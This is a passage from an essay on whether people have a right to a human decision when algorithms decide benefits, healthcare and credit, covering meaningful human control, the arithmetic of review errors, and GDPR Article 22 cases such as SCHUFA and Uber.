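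Shany also argues that power over someone's fate implies a higher rank, so subjecting people to automated decisions may suggest that machines stand above human beings. But software that decides benefits claims has no authority of its own. Legislators made the rules and the office chose the software, and stopping at a red light doesn't make a driver inferior to it. The argument is more convincing when the staff can't overrule the software and can only tell the claimant that they have no way to change the decision. Giving someone in the office the power to overrule the software would solve this, even if it decided every claim first.

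A related complaint is that programs judge people by what others like them have done. Huq replies that human officials generalise too, and that any prediction has to. He thinks the complaint is stronger when the decision is about what someone did in the past, and illustrates this with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room can guess that the screen is blue and will usually be right. A friend who looks at the screen has a different kind of evidence, because what she believes depends on what it shows.

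An office that accuses a claimant of fraud because most people with similar records cheat is guessing in the same way. An altered payslip would be evidence about that particular claimant. This difference is a good reason to demand individual evidence before accusing anyone, but not to require that a person decide, because a program can examine a payslip too.

### A hearing

The best-known case for a human hearing comes from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only because "one conscientious human being" checked.

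Huq takes the case seriously but thinks it misleads, because it draws attention to one mistake rather than the total number. Human review can add mistakes. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Some people who appeal will also not deserve to win. Huq imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the program rightly refused but who are good at arguing. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades their children deserved.

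In the benefits office, whether appeals reduce the number of mistakes depends on how many of them are justified. Suppose the program's 500 mistakes include 250 wrongful refusals, and 750 refused claimants appeal to officials who get 8% of appeals wrong. If 150 of the appeals are justified, the officials correct 138 mistakes and wrongly reverse 48 sound decisions. If only 50 are justified, they correct 46 mistakes and wrongly reverse 56 sound decisions.

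| Who decides | Wrong decisions per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Officials alone | 800 |
| Program alone | 500 |
| Program, with 150 justified appeals out of 750 | 410 |
| Program, with 50 justified appeals out of 750 | 510 |

Huq is right that appeals can make things worse, but in this example they add only ten mistakes, compared with the 300 added by having officials decide every claim. The office could also change who appeals by writing clearer refusal letters and paying for advisers. The figures depend on officials being as accurate on appeals as on ordinary claims, but officials may be less accurate if appeals are harder.

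Appeals also have a moral justification that doesn't depend on the total number of mistakes. Huq points out that a mistake isn't automatically a wrong, since criminal courts knowingly accept a small risk of convicting the innocent. But an office that can be excused for making a mistake can still wrong someone by failing to correct it. If Taylor can show that the record is wrong and the office replies by citing its low error rate, it is wronging her from then on.

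Huq also argues that new reasons can't matter when the law allows only a fixed list of facts. But even if a criminal record is the only fact that counts, the office still has to get the record right. Huq would rather improve the data for everyone. An office should do that, but it won't give Taylor anywhere to live in the meantime.

None of this proves that a human must hear her. Huq was writing in 2020 about tools that mostly sort people by fixed categories, but a current language model can read her letter and respond to a fact that nobody anticipated. The remaining reasons for having a person available are practical. A second program may share the first one's faulty data and repeat its mistake, and a fluent explanation may not match how the system reached its decision. Shany therefore wants explanations to be authentic as well as intelligible. If engineers solved both problems, a good hearing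 by a machine might be enough to correct errors.

### Someone to answer for it

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies denies that machines can bear moral responsibility, and worries that people could become "crumple zones", there only to absorb liability. A junior official made to sign whatever the program decides would be in that position, because she could be blamed for the outcome without having any real control over it.

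Answering for a decision means explaining it, facing criticism and correcting it if it is wrong. The head of the benefits office can do all of this for decisions made by a program she chose, without deciding any claims herself. She may be better able to do it than the official on the case, because she can have the program changed. She would need records good enough to investigate individual complaints, since a refused claimant learns very little from a general defence of the program.

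The companies that build these systems also have to answer for them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. Having a person make the final decision wouldn't achieve that, and it could make the developer's role harder to see.

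John Tasioulas gives a reason to care about who makes a decision as well as who answers for it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tasioulas, 2023) describes ethics as being about the right way to conduct our lives. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), he argues that the debate about AI judges has concentrated on outputs, such as whether decisions follow the law, and has neglected explainability, answerability and reciprocity. He doesn't rule out that AI could properly replace a judge in some contexts.

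Reciprocity is the hardest of the three to get from a machine. A judge who sends a thief to prison could be tried under the same law, but a program couldn't, however willing its owners are to answer for it. This matters most when a decision expresses blame. A criminal sentence condemns the offender's act on behalf of a community, and it is hard to see how something that can't itself be condemned could do that. Huq comes close to agreeing, since he accepts that machines may be unsuitable for decisions whose main purpose is to assign blame. But an office that calculates a housing allowance isn't blaming anyone, so reciprocity gives the claimant little reason to want a human official to decide.

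### Mercy and the unexpected case

Suppose a woman files her claim two days late because her son was dying in hospital, and the rules make no exception. The program applies the rules correctly and refuses her, so the refusal counts as one of the 9,500 right decisions. Accuracy figures can't show that a rule has produced a cruel result.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. They add that algorithms aren't ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and may never be. That last possibility now seems less likely, since a language model would easily identify a son's death as a reason for leniency, but this doesn't settle whether an office should let it grant an exception.

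Huq objects that mercy can't support a right, because nobody is entitled to it. But people can have a right to ask for something without a right to receive it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives anyone under sentence of death the right to seek a pardon or a lighter sentence, and leaves the state free to refuse. A claimant could similarly be entitled to have someone with discretion consider her request.

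Discretion also has drawbacks, since officials are moved by some stories more than others, and the most articulate claimants may benefit most. When the same hardship recurs, the office should write an exception into the rules, which a program can then apply evenly. A few people still need the authority to make exceptions for hardships that nobody has thought of yet, while the program can go on deciding ordinary claims.

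### People ruling people

Another argument for human decisions is that self-government means being ruled by fellow citizens. If citizens elect the legislators who write the benefit rules, a program that applies those rules faithfully doesn't take power away from the citizens. It may even serve them better than officials who dislike the rules and quietly ignore them. The argument does count against letting a program decide the aims of the rules, including how to balance generosity against cost. It therefore requires people to make the rules and be able to change them, but not to decide each benefit claim.

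Human officials also limit what a government can do. A government that wants to deport thousands of people unlawfully needs thousands of others to help, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Huq recognises that machines make state power easier to use, and gives the example of armed drones that could kill without a human operator. If keeping people involved meant fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort, he thinks there might plausibly be an obligation to keep them involved. But he doubts that an individual right to a human decision is a good remedy for concentrated power, and suggests that other institutions could check it instead.

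He seems too optimistic about those other institutions. A government can replace a few auditors much more easily than a whole police force. This argument does require human decision-makers, and many of them. But it applies mainly where the state uses force or takes something away, as Robodebt did. When the state is paying someone's rent, relying on many people to decide only delays the payment.

### Is there a human right to a human decision?

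Shany thinks a right to a human decision is emerging. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, he traces the idea from a French law of 1978 to European data protection law, an African Union convention and a Chinese statute of 2021. He argues that new human rights tend to gain acceptance through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support, and that this one has made progress on all three. But in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) acknowledges that these criteria mostly describe how new rights have won acceptance in the past. The spread of such laws therefore doesn't show that the right is justified.

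Many of Shany's moral claims are about bias, arbitrariness, secrecy and lack of accountability, and Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine would deal with much of this. Shany also argues that machines can't feel or honestly express compassion, and that people may find it humiliating to be under a machine's authority and have no part in decisions about their own lives. That could still be true of a perfectly calibrated program. It explains why someone might want to talk to a person, but it is a weaker reason to let a person decide about her rent if that person would make more mistakes than the machine.

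The right Shany proposes is fairly modest. It would cover significant decisions, such as those on immigration, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not social media feeds or special offers. He thinks it could be satisfied by either effective human oversight or an accessible appeal to a person who can really reconsider the case. He also expects some people to demand AI that performs better than humans, perhaps citing the rights to health and to the benefits of scientific progress.

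So Shany and Huq could both let the program decide the benefit claims first. They disagree about whether a refused claimant may then insist that a person review the decision. Shany's position is stronger, at least for benefits, because a well-run appeal can reduce the total number of mistakes, and even a poorly targeted one adds few. Huq is right that appeals can't replace testing the program as a whole, since people who don't know they have lost something won't appeal.

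### What people find fair

Experiments suggest that most people prefer human judges, but that the preference depends on the case and the procedure. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2022) found that people thought algorithmic judges would be cheaper and faster but trusted human ones more. Their trust in algorithms was especially low in emotionally complicated cases. People would presumably trust an algorithm less with a custody dispute than with an unpaid invoice.

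*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) also found that people considered AI judges less fair than human judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions people could interpret. The preference for human judges seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on concerns about dignity.

People's preference for a human decision also depends on whether they trust the human alternative. Min Kyung Lee and Katherine Rich (2021) asked Americans about skin cancer screening by a doctor or an AI. People who trusted the medical system preferred the doctor, but Black participants who distrusted it trusted the AI about as much as the doctor.

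All three experiments took place before chatbots became common, so few participants would have used software that could respond to their side of the story. If people mainly doubt a machine's accuracy and thoroughness, their preference for human judges should weaken as they get used to better systems. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that public preferences may shift towards AI in time. A kind official can also make someone feel fairly treated and still get the claim wrong. But offices can't ignore these feelings, because someone who expects an unfair hearing may never apply for money she is owed.

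### Which decisions need a person

The arguments for a human decision vary in strength with what is at stake and what the decision expresses. A reasonable division would be:

| What the decision needs | Examples | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Criminal convictions and sentences, lethal force, taking a child from its parents | The decision expresses blame, uses force or depends on contested values |
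| A program may decide, with appeal to a person | Benefits, loans, job applications, school grades | Mistakes are serious, but a person can correct them afterwards |
| Neither | Song recommendations, spam filters, benefit claims granted in full | Little is at stake, or the person affected got everything she asked for |

In the first group, a program can still supply evidence or point out inconsistencies, but a person has to make the judgement and take responsibility for it. This may make decisions less accurate, and the loss of accuracy could become too great to accept. If a program's evidence showed that a court was about to imprison an innocent man, the judge should accept the evidence and acquit him. Nobody should defend convicting him on the ground that human beings had made the decision.

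For the second group, an appeal has to come before the claimant loses her home. An office could also let people choose an official from the start. The claimant would be accepting an 8% risk of a mistake instead of 5%, which is her choice when the loss is her own. But officials would also wrongly approve more claims at public expense, so the office may reasonably limit this option if it becomes popular. The third group still needs audits, because a program that wrongly grants thousands of claims wastes money that others need, even though no claimant will complain.

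Bail is a harder case. The decision depends largely on a prediction, which programs may make better than judges, but it can also put someone in jail before any court has found them guilty. One solution is to let a program release people but allow only a judge to detain them. Most low-risk defendants would then go home sooner, and anyone who might be detained could still argue their case to a judge.

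A benefit claim can also move from one group to another. While the office is only working out what a woman is owed, a program can decide, as long as she can appeal. If the office then concludes that she lied and wants to punish her, a person should hear her side and then decide whether to do so.

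## What must be true for human intervention to be meaningful?

An official may hear a claimant before deciding whether to punish her and still just approve what the software recommends. Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced this problem early, and the best-known theory of meaningful control grew out of their debate.

### The debate about weapons

In March 2013 a British minister assured parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, objected that this phrase needed defining, because even a fully autonomous weapon has someone who sets the limits of its mission. The group asked for "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. The operator would need to know why the system had picked the target, what was around it and what the weapon would do there. The operator would also have to start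 the attack and be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer gives the prompt.

Others adopted the phrase but dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that the shorter phrase could mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The same ambiguity affects civilian systems. The head of the tax office, for example, controls the program but never sees individual returns.

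States haven't agreed on what makes human intervention meaningful. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers testing and predictability essential to meaningful control, presumably because a commander can't control effects she can't foresee. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept states from opening treaty negotiations in November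 2026. The experts will draft a text over the next two years, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the phrase exactly. Van den Hoven was also the rapporteur of the EGE's statement. The paper starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that she ought to go out and help an injured neighbour but be unable to. Her behaviour doesn't respond to her reasons, so she isn't to blame. The paper applies both requirements to people and machines working together.

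"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" turns responsiveness to reasons into a *tracking* condition. A system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, an image classifier correctly sorted photos of wolves and huskies, but it did so by checking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photos. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A good record therefore doesn't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. One also has to ask what the system would have done if the relevant facts had been different.

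The reasons can belong to someone other than the system's operator. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws that legislators made, whatever its passenger thinks of them. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control of it and deserves the blame.

The theory leaves open which reasons are relevant, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether a system is under control. *Meaningful human control* (2021) adds that engineers still lacked a general description of the properties a system needs to meet the conditions. A later refinement by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up, distinguishes reasons close to an action from more distant ones. For example, an AI assistant that schedules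 every meeting its user asks for tracks her immediate reasons, but it fails to track her more distant ones if the meetings gradually fill the afternoons she wanted to keep for her children.

The requirement that the process be one's own becomes the *tracing* condition. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She needn't be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be in no state to avoid a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

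The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Then no one meets the condition, even though everyone means well and someone knows each relevant fact.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look more closely at the person whose job is to watch the system. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things:

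- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the system, the risks and the likely results of stepping in.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
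- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

A human overseer who has power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. If she also has fitting intentions, she is effective. All four come in degrees, and how much of each she needs depends on the context.

Employers can easily undermine these conditions without meaning to. A recruiter has conflicting roles if she must correct unfair rankings but also hire the candidates who look best. An overseer who must file a report whenever she overrules the system has a reason to agree with it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

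### A signature on every decision

Suppose a hospital has too few places on its rehabilitation ward for stroke patients. A program scores each patient's need and proposes places for those with the highest scores. A consultant reads every proposal and signs or changes it. She has the authority to overrule the program, she is alert, and she wants her patients to recover. But the developers had no good data on need, so they trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and nobody told the consultant. Rosa, a patient who rarely saw a doctor because she couldn't take time off work, has cost the health service very little. The program gives her a low score, and the consultant takes this to mean Rosa will manage at home and signs the proposal.

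The consultant has three of the four things she needs on Sterz and colleagues' account, but lacks the fourth, knowledge. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the program fails to track need, much as the classifier failed to track wolves. Rosa's score wouldn't change if she needed more help but her predicted costs stayed the same. Tracing fails too, because the consultant, who accepts responsibility for her patients, misunderstands the score, and the developers, who understand it, leave the patients to the doctors.

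In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found this flaw in a program widely used in the United States. The program predicted patients' costs, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the program gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients.

Telling the consultant what the score measures would mean that someone both understood the system and was responsible for it. But she would have to judge every patient's need herself, with little help from the score. Retraining the program on a better measure of need would fix the problem more thoroughly. The hospital could also hide the score until she had written down her own opinion. Sterz and colleagues discuss this precaution because people who see a system's output first tend to notice whatever fits it. Had the hospital done this, she might have asked why Rosa's score was so low.

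Taking away the consultant's power would cause a different failure. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. A consultant who could only sign might come to feel, correctly, that the decisions weren't really hers.

### When review adds mistakes

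Like the officials who hear benefit appeals, even a well-informed reviewer with real power will sometimes overrule the program when it is right, which can leave patients worse off. Let *p* be the share of the program's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of the wrong ones that she catches and corrects, and *f* the share of the right ones that she wrongly overturns. Review removes a share *h·p* of all outputs from the mistakes and adds a share *f·(1−p)*, so it reduces the total only if

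*h·p > f·(1−p)*.

Suppose the program produces 1,000 outputs, with *p* at 5%, *h* at 60% and *f* at 4%. She corrects 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and misses 20. She also overturns 38 of the 950 right ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 58. She overturns only a small share of the right outputs, but there are nineteen times as many of them as wrong ones, so she introduces more mistakes than she corrects.

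The more accurate a program is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on it. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the program's mistakes. If the program is wrong 20% of the time, she improves overall accuracy only if she overturns fewer than 15% of its correct outputs. That limit falls to about 3% if the program is wrong 5% of the time, and to about 0.6% if it is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who improved accuracy last year may therefore reduce it after the program is updated, even if she works the same way.

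She also needs time. If she has to review 200 cases in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each, even without breaks. That might be enough to spot a missing signature, but hardly enough to find out whether a patient can climb the stairs to her flat.

Sterz and colleagues mention giving reviewers only a selection of outputs. Suppose the hospital flags the 200 proposals with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 30 of the 50 mistakes. With the same *h* and *f*, the consultant corrects 18 mistakes and adds about 7, which brings the total down from 50 to 39. She may well do better than that, because she has twelve minutes for each flagged case if she takes the five days that the full thousand would have taken. But nobody looks at the other 20 mistakes, and Rosa's is probably among them, because a cost prediction can have a high confidence score and still be a poor guide to need.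 The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) wants welfare systems to pass unclear cases to a person, but warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that systems often can't reliably assess their own limits.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is rarely right. If each of the 30 mistakes she corrects would have left someone permanently disabled, and each of the 38 she adds delays someone by a week, patients are better off with her. The formula also doesn't show whether her intervention was meaningful. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight partly by whether it improves decisions, which would exclude a reviewer who raised the total from 50 mistakes to 58, however carefully she read the files. It seems clearer to separate meaningful intervention from better results, because someone who considers a case and gets it wrong has still intervened. A hospital needs to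 know both whether its reviewers think about their cases and whether the results improve. It can find the real values of *h* and *f* only by measuring them.

### Taking part in the decision

The EGE asked for human participation as well as intervention, and even a perfect reviewer wouldn't provide that participation. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for usually concentrating on the judge, doctor or caseworker and paying less attention to whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

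Rosa would need to be told that a program had a part in the decision. She would need reasons specific enough to answer. She can't dispute "your score was 41", but if the reason is "you have rarely needed medical care", she can explain why. She would need a chance to be heard by someone who hasn't made up their mind, preferably before the hospital sends her home. And she would need to be able to contest the result, so that someone with the authority to change it must review it and give her an answer. These protections depend on each other, since a right of appeal is of little use to her if she doesn't know what she is appealing against.

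Researchers have also proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed her result. Ji objects that this approach usually takes the system's target for granted. In Rosa's case, an accurate explanation would be that she would have got a different result if her medical bills had been larger. She couldn't act on that, but anyone who read it would see that the program was measuring the wrong thing.

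A careful consultant can't replace Rosa's participation, partly because she knows things that aren't in her file. Even a complete file wouldn't settle what matters most to her. She might accept a higher risk of falling if it meant going back to teaching the piano, and that is a choice about her own life. The consultant is still needed, because some stroke patients can't speak, and others are too ill or too polite to object.

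People can also take part without having influence. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Ji cites critics who warn that such participation may only make a system look legitimate.

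The "illusion of opting" in Ji's title is a subtler failure. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for big decisions that change people, can't easily be undone and leave them aware of the life they didn't choose. People can also drift into a new life by small steps, without confronting the choice. In Ji's view, AI creates an illusion of opting when people appear to choose but a system has already shaped which futures seem realistic to them. Suppose the hospital gives Rosa a tablet showing three care homes, ranked by how well they suit her. She compares them, picks one and signs a consent form, but nobody has mentioned that six weeks of rehabilitation might have let her go home. Although she has formally made a decision, she has drifted into living in a care home.

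This idea is hard to turn into a test. Doctors, relatives and brochures also affect which options a patient considers, and Ji accepts that some outside influence is unavoidable. But the idea is a useful warning against treating a signed form or a long list of options as proof that someone took part. A more practical test would be whether Rosa could have learned what the list left out and asked for it.

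### When to intervene

People can step in at several points in a system's life, and each allows different repairs:

| When people intervene | What they can repair | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| During design | A wrong target or poor data, for every future patient | Cases that nobody foresaw |
| Before a decision takes effect | A mistake about one patient, before it harms her | Patterns visible only across many cases |
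| While the system runs | A pattern of mistakes, by changing or stopping the system | Harm it has already done |
| Afterwards | A false record, lost money, the rule behind the decision | Lost time, health or life |

The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. This works for a mistake about one patient, such as a record that confuses her with someone else. But Rosa's consultant reviewed the decision before it took effect, and the review made no difference because the mistake was in the system's design. The developers would have helped more patients by choosing a better measure of need than consultants could by approving individual decisions.

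Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda has argued that careful planning can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control needn't be close to the event in time or space, but doubt that present procedures ensure commanders understand these weapons well enough. They also point out that designers can change the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, a city could give self-driving cars separate lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists.

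Sometimes there is no time to intervene in an individual case. When two aircraft are about to collide, pilots by default defer to an automatic system that steers them apart. The pilots' main responsibility then comes before the flight, when they have to check, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. Its designers must make such a check possible. A hospital, by contrast, has days to decide about a place in rehabilitation, which is long enough to ask the patient.

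Intervening afterwards is often the only option left, and it may come too late to help much. Stroke patients usually make most of their recovery in the first few months, so if Rosa wins her appeal after half a year, the place will do her less good. Ji argues that institutions should keep lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, and should help people regain options that an earlier recommendation closed off. For Rosa, this might mean extra therapy and help at home as well as the late place. The hospital should also search its records for other patients who were denied a place because their bills were low.

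## What does the law count as meaningful human intervention?

In Europe, Rosa's right to demand any of this depends largely on what her consultant did. Data protection law gives the strongest rights to people subject to fully automated decisions, but her consultant signed every proposal. If that signature counts as human involvement, Rosa loses those rights, even though the consultant didn't know what the score measured.

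*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, distinguishes two roles for human review in UK law. Human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated". Organisations must also carry it out to comply with the law, for instance when someone asks for a person to reconsider a program's decision. Most of the difficulty comes from the first role.

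### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a similarly significant effect.

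Three exceptions let an organisation leave a decision to a machine: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the minimum safeguards are the rights to obtain human intervention, give one's point of view and contest the decision (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require human intervention to be one of them. A benefit claimant, who can't take her case to another agency, may therefore have a weaker guarantee of human intervention than someone applying for a credit card.

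Article 22 doesn't define "solely". In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities said that the article still covers a decision if a human gives it only a token review, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. They also read the article as a prohibition, although its wording suggests a right that people have to invoke. The difference matters to people who don't know that a program rejected them. If they only had a right to object, a company could automate every rejection and wait for complaints.

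In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as a list of cases in which organisations may leave decisions to machines. The proposal would also have let a company call automation necessary for a contract even when an employee could have made the decision. By early 2026 a compromise text in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, had dropped the change. In October 2026 Rijo still cited the original wording as the law.

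### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, and argued that it merely supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender were treated as making the decision, the applicant would be entitled to an explanation only from the lender, which would not know how the agency had calculated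 the score.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a bank clerk at the end of the process. But the court set no threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the clerk relied on it. A clerk who follows the score in 98 of 100 cases may be copying it, or may have checked every file and found the score nearly always right. To tell which, a regulator would have to know what the clerk looked at and how long she took.

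SCHUFA was a separate company, whereas Rosa's hospital itself used the program. The court's reasoning still seems to apply, since the patient depends on the score in the same way. The hospital could reply that a consultant who reads every proposal isn't drawing strongly on a score, and the ruling doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what people can find out about automated decisions. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested the customer might not pay. The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complicated formula isn't enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be.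 If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

The court linked this duty to the right to contest, because people can't challenge a result they don't understand. Such an explanation could have exposed the flaw in Rosa's score. But the duty might not extend beyond decisions covered by Article 22. If the consultant's signature takes Rosa's case outside that article, she might lose the explanation as well as the review.

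### Uber's drivers

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far came from a case in which no human reviewed the decisions. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the authority's summary, in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions.

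The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. A blocked driver could earn nothing from the app. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

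The authority says Uber has stopped the violations, but the company has appealed. A spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said Uber's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The appeal may depend on when those reviews took place and what the reviewers did. Reviewing suspensions afterwards wouldn't answer Verdier's objection, because the driver has already lost the work by then.

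If no one reviewed the decisions, the case can't show how much review would have been enough. An earlier judgment, from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023, is more useful on that point. It concerned Uber's removal of several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had taken part in the removal decisions, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown their role to be much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

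Enforcement was also slow. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on the drivers' behalf in 2020, and the fine came six years later. The fine goes to the state, so drivers have to claim their lost income separately.

### The UK's new rule

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* loosened this part of it by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

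Organisations in the UK may now leave most kinds of significant decision to machines if they provide four safeguards. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

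Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that uses such data for a solely automated decision needs the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. This rule would cover a score built from Rosa's medical history unless her consultant's review counted as meaningful, so a British hospital would have a strong reason to argue that it did.

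Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations on whether human involvement in particular kinds of case counts as meaningful, which they could use either to rule out token reviews or to accept them.

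Article 22C also omits the word "meaningful", which would help there. It lets people obtain "human intervention" after a solely automated decision, but doesn't specify what the person who intervenes must do. The text doesn't rule out an official rereading the same score and confirming it, though a court would probably not accept that.

The Act has separate provisions for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if the suspect never learns of it. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so the rule would not apply if an analyst had such an opportunity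 but never used it.

### The regulator's criteria

The most detailed attempt to define meaningful involvement is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026 on automated decision-making. According to the draft, a human should:

- assess and review the decision at an appropriate point, to ensure an actual impact on the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
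- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
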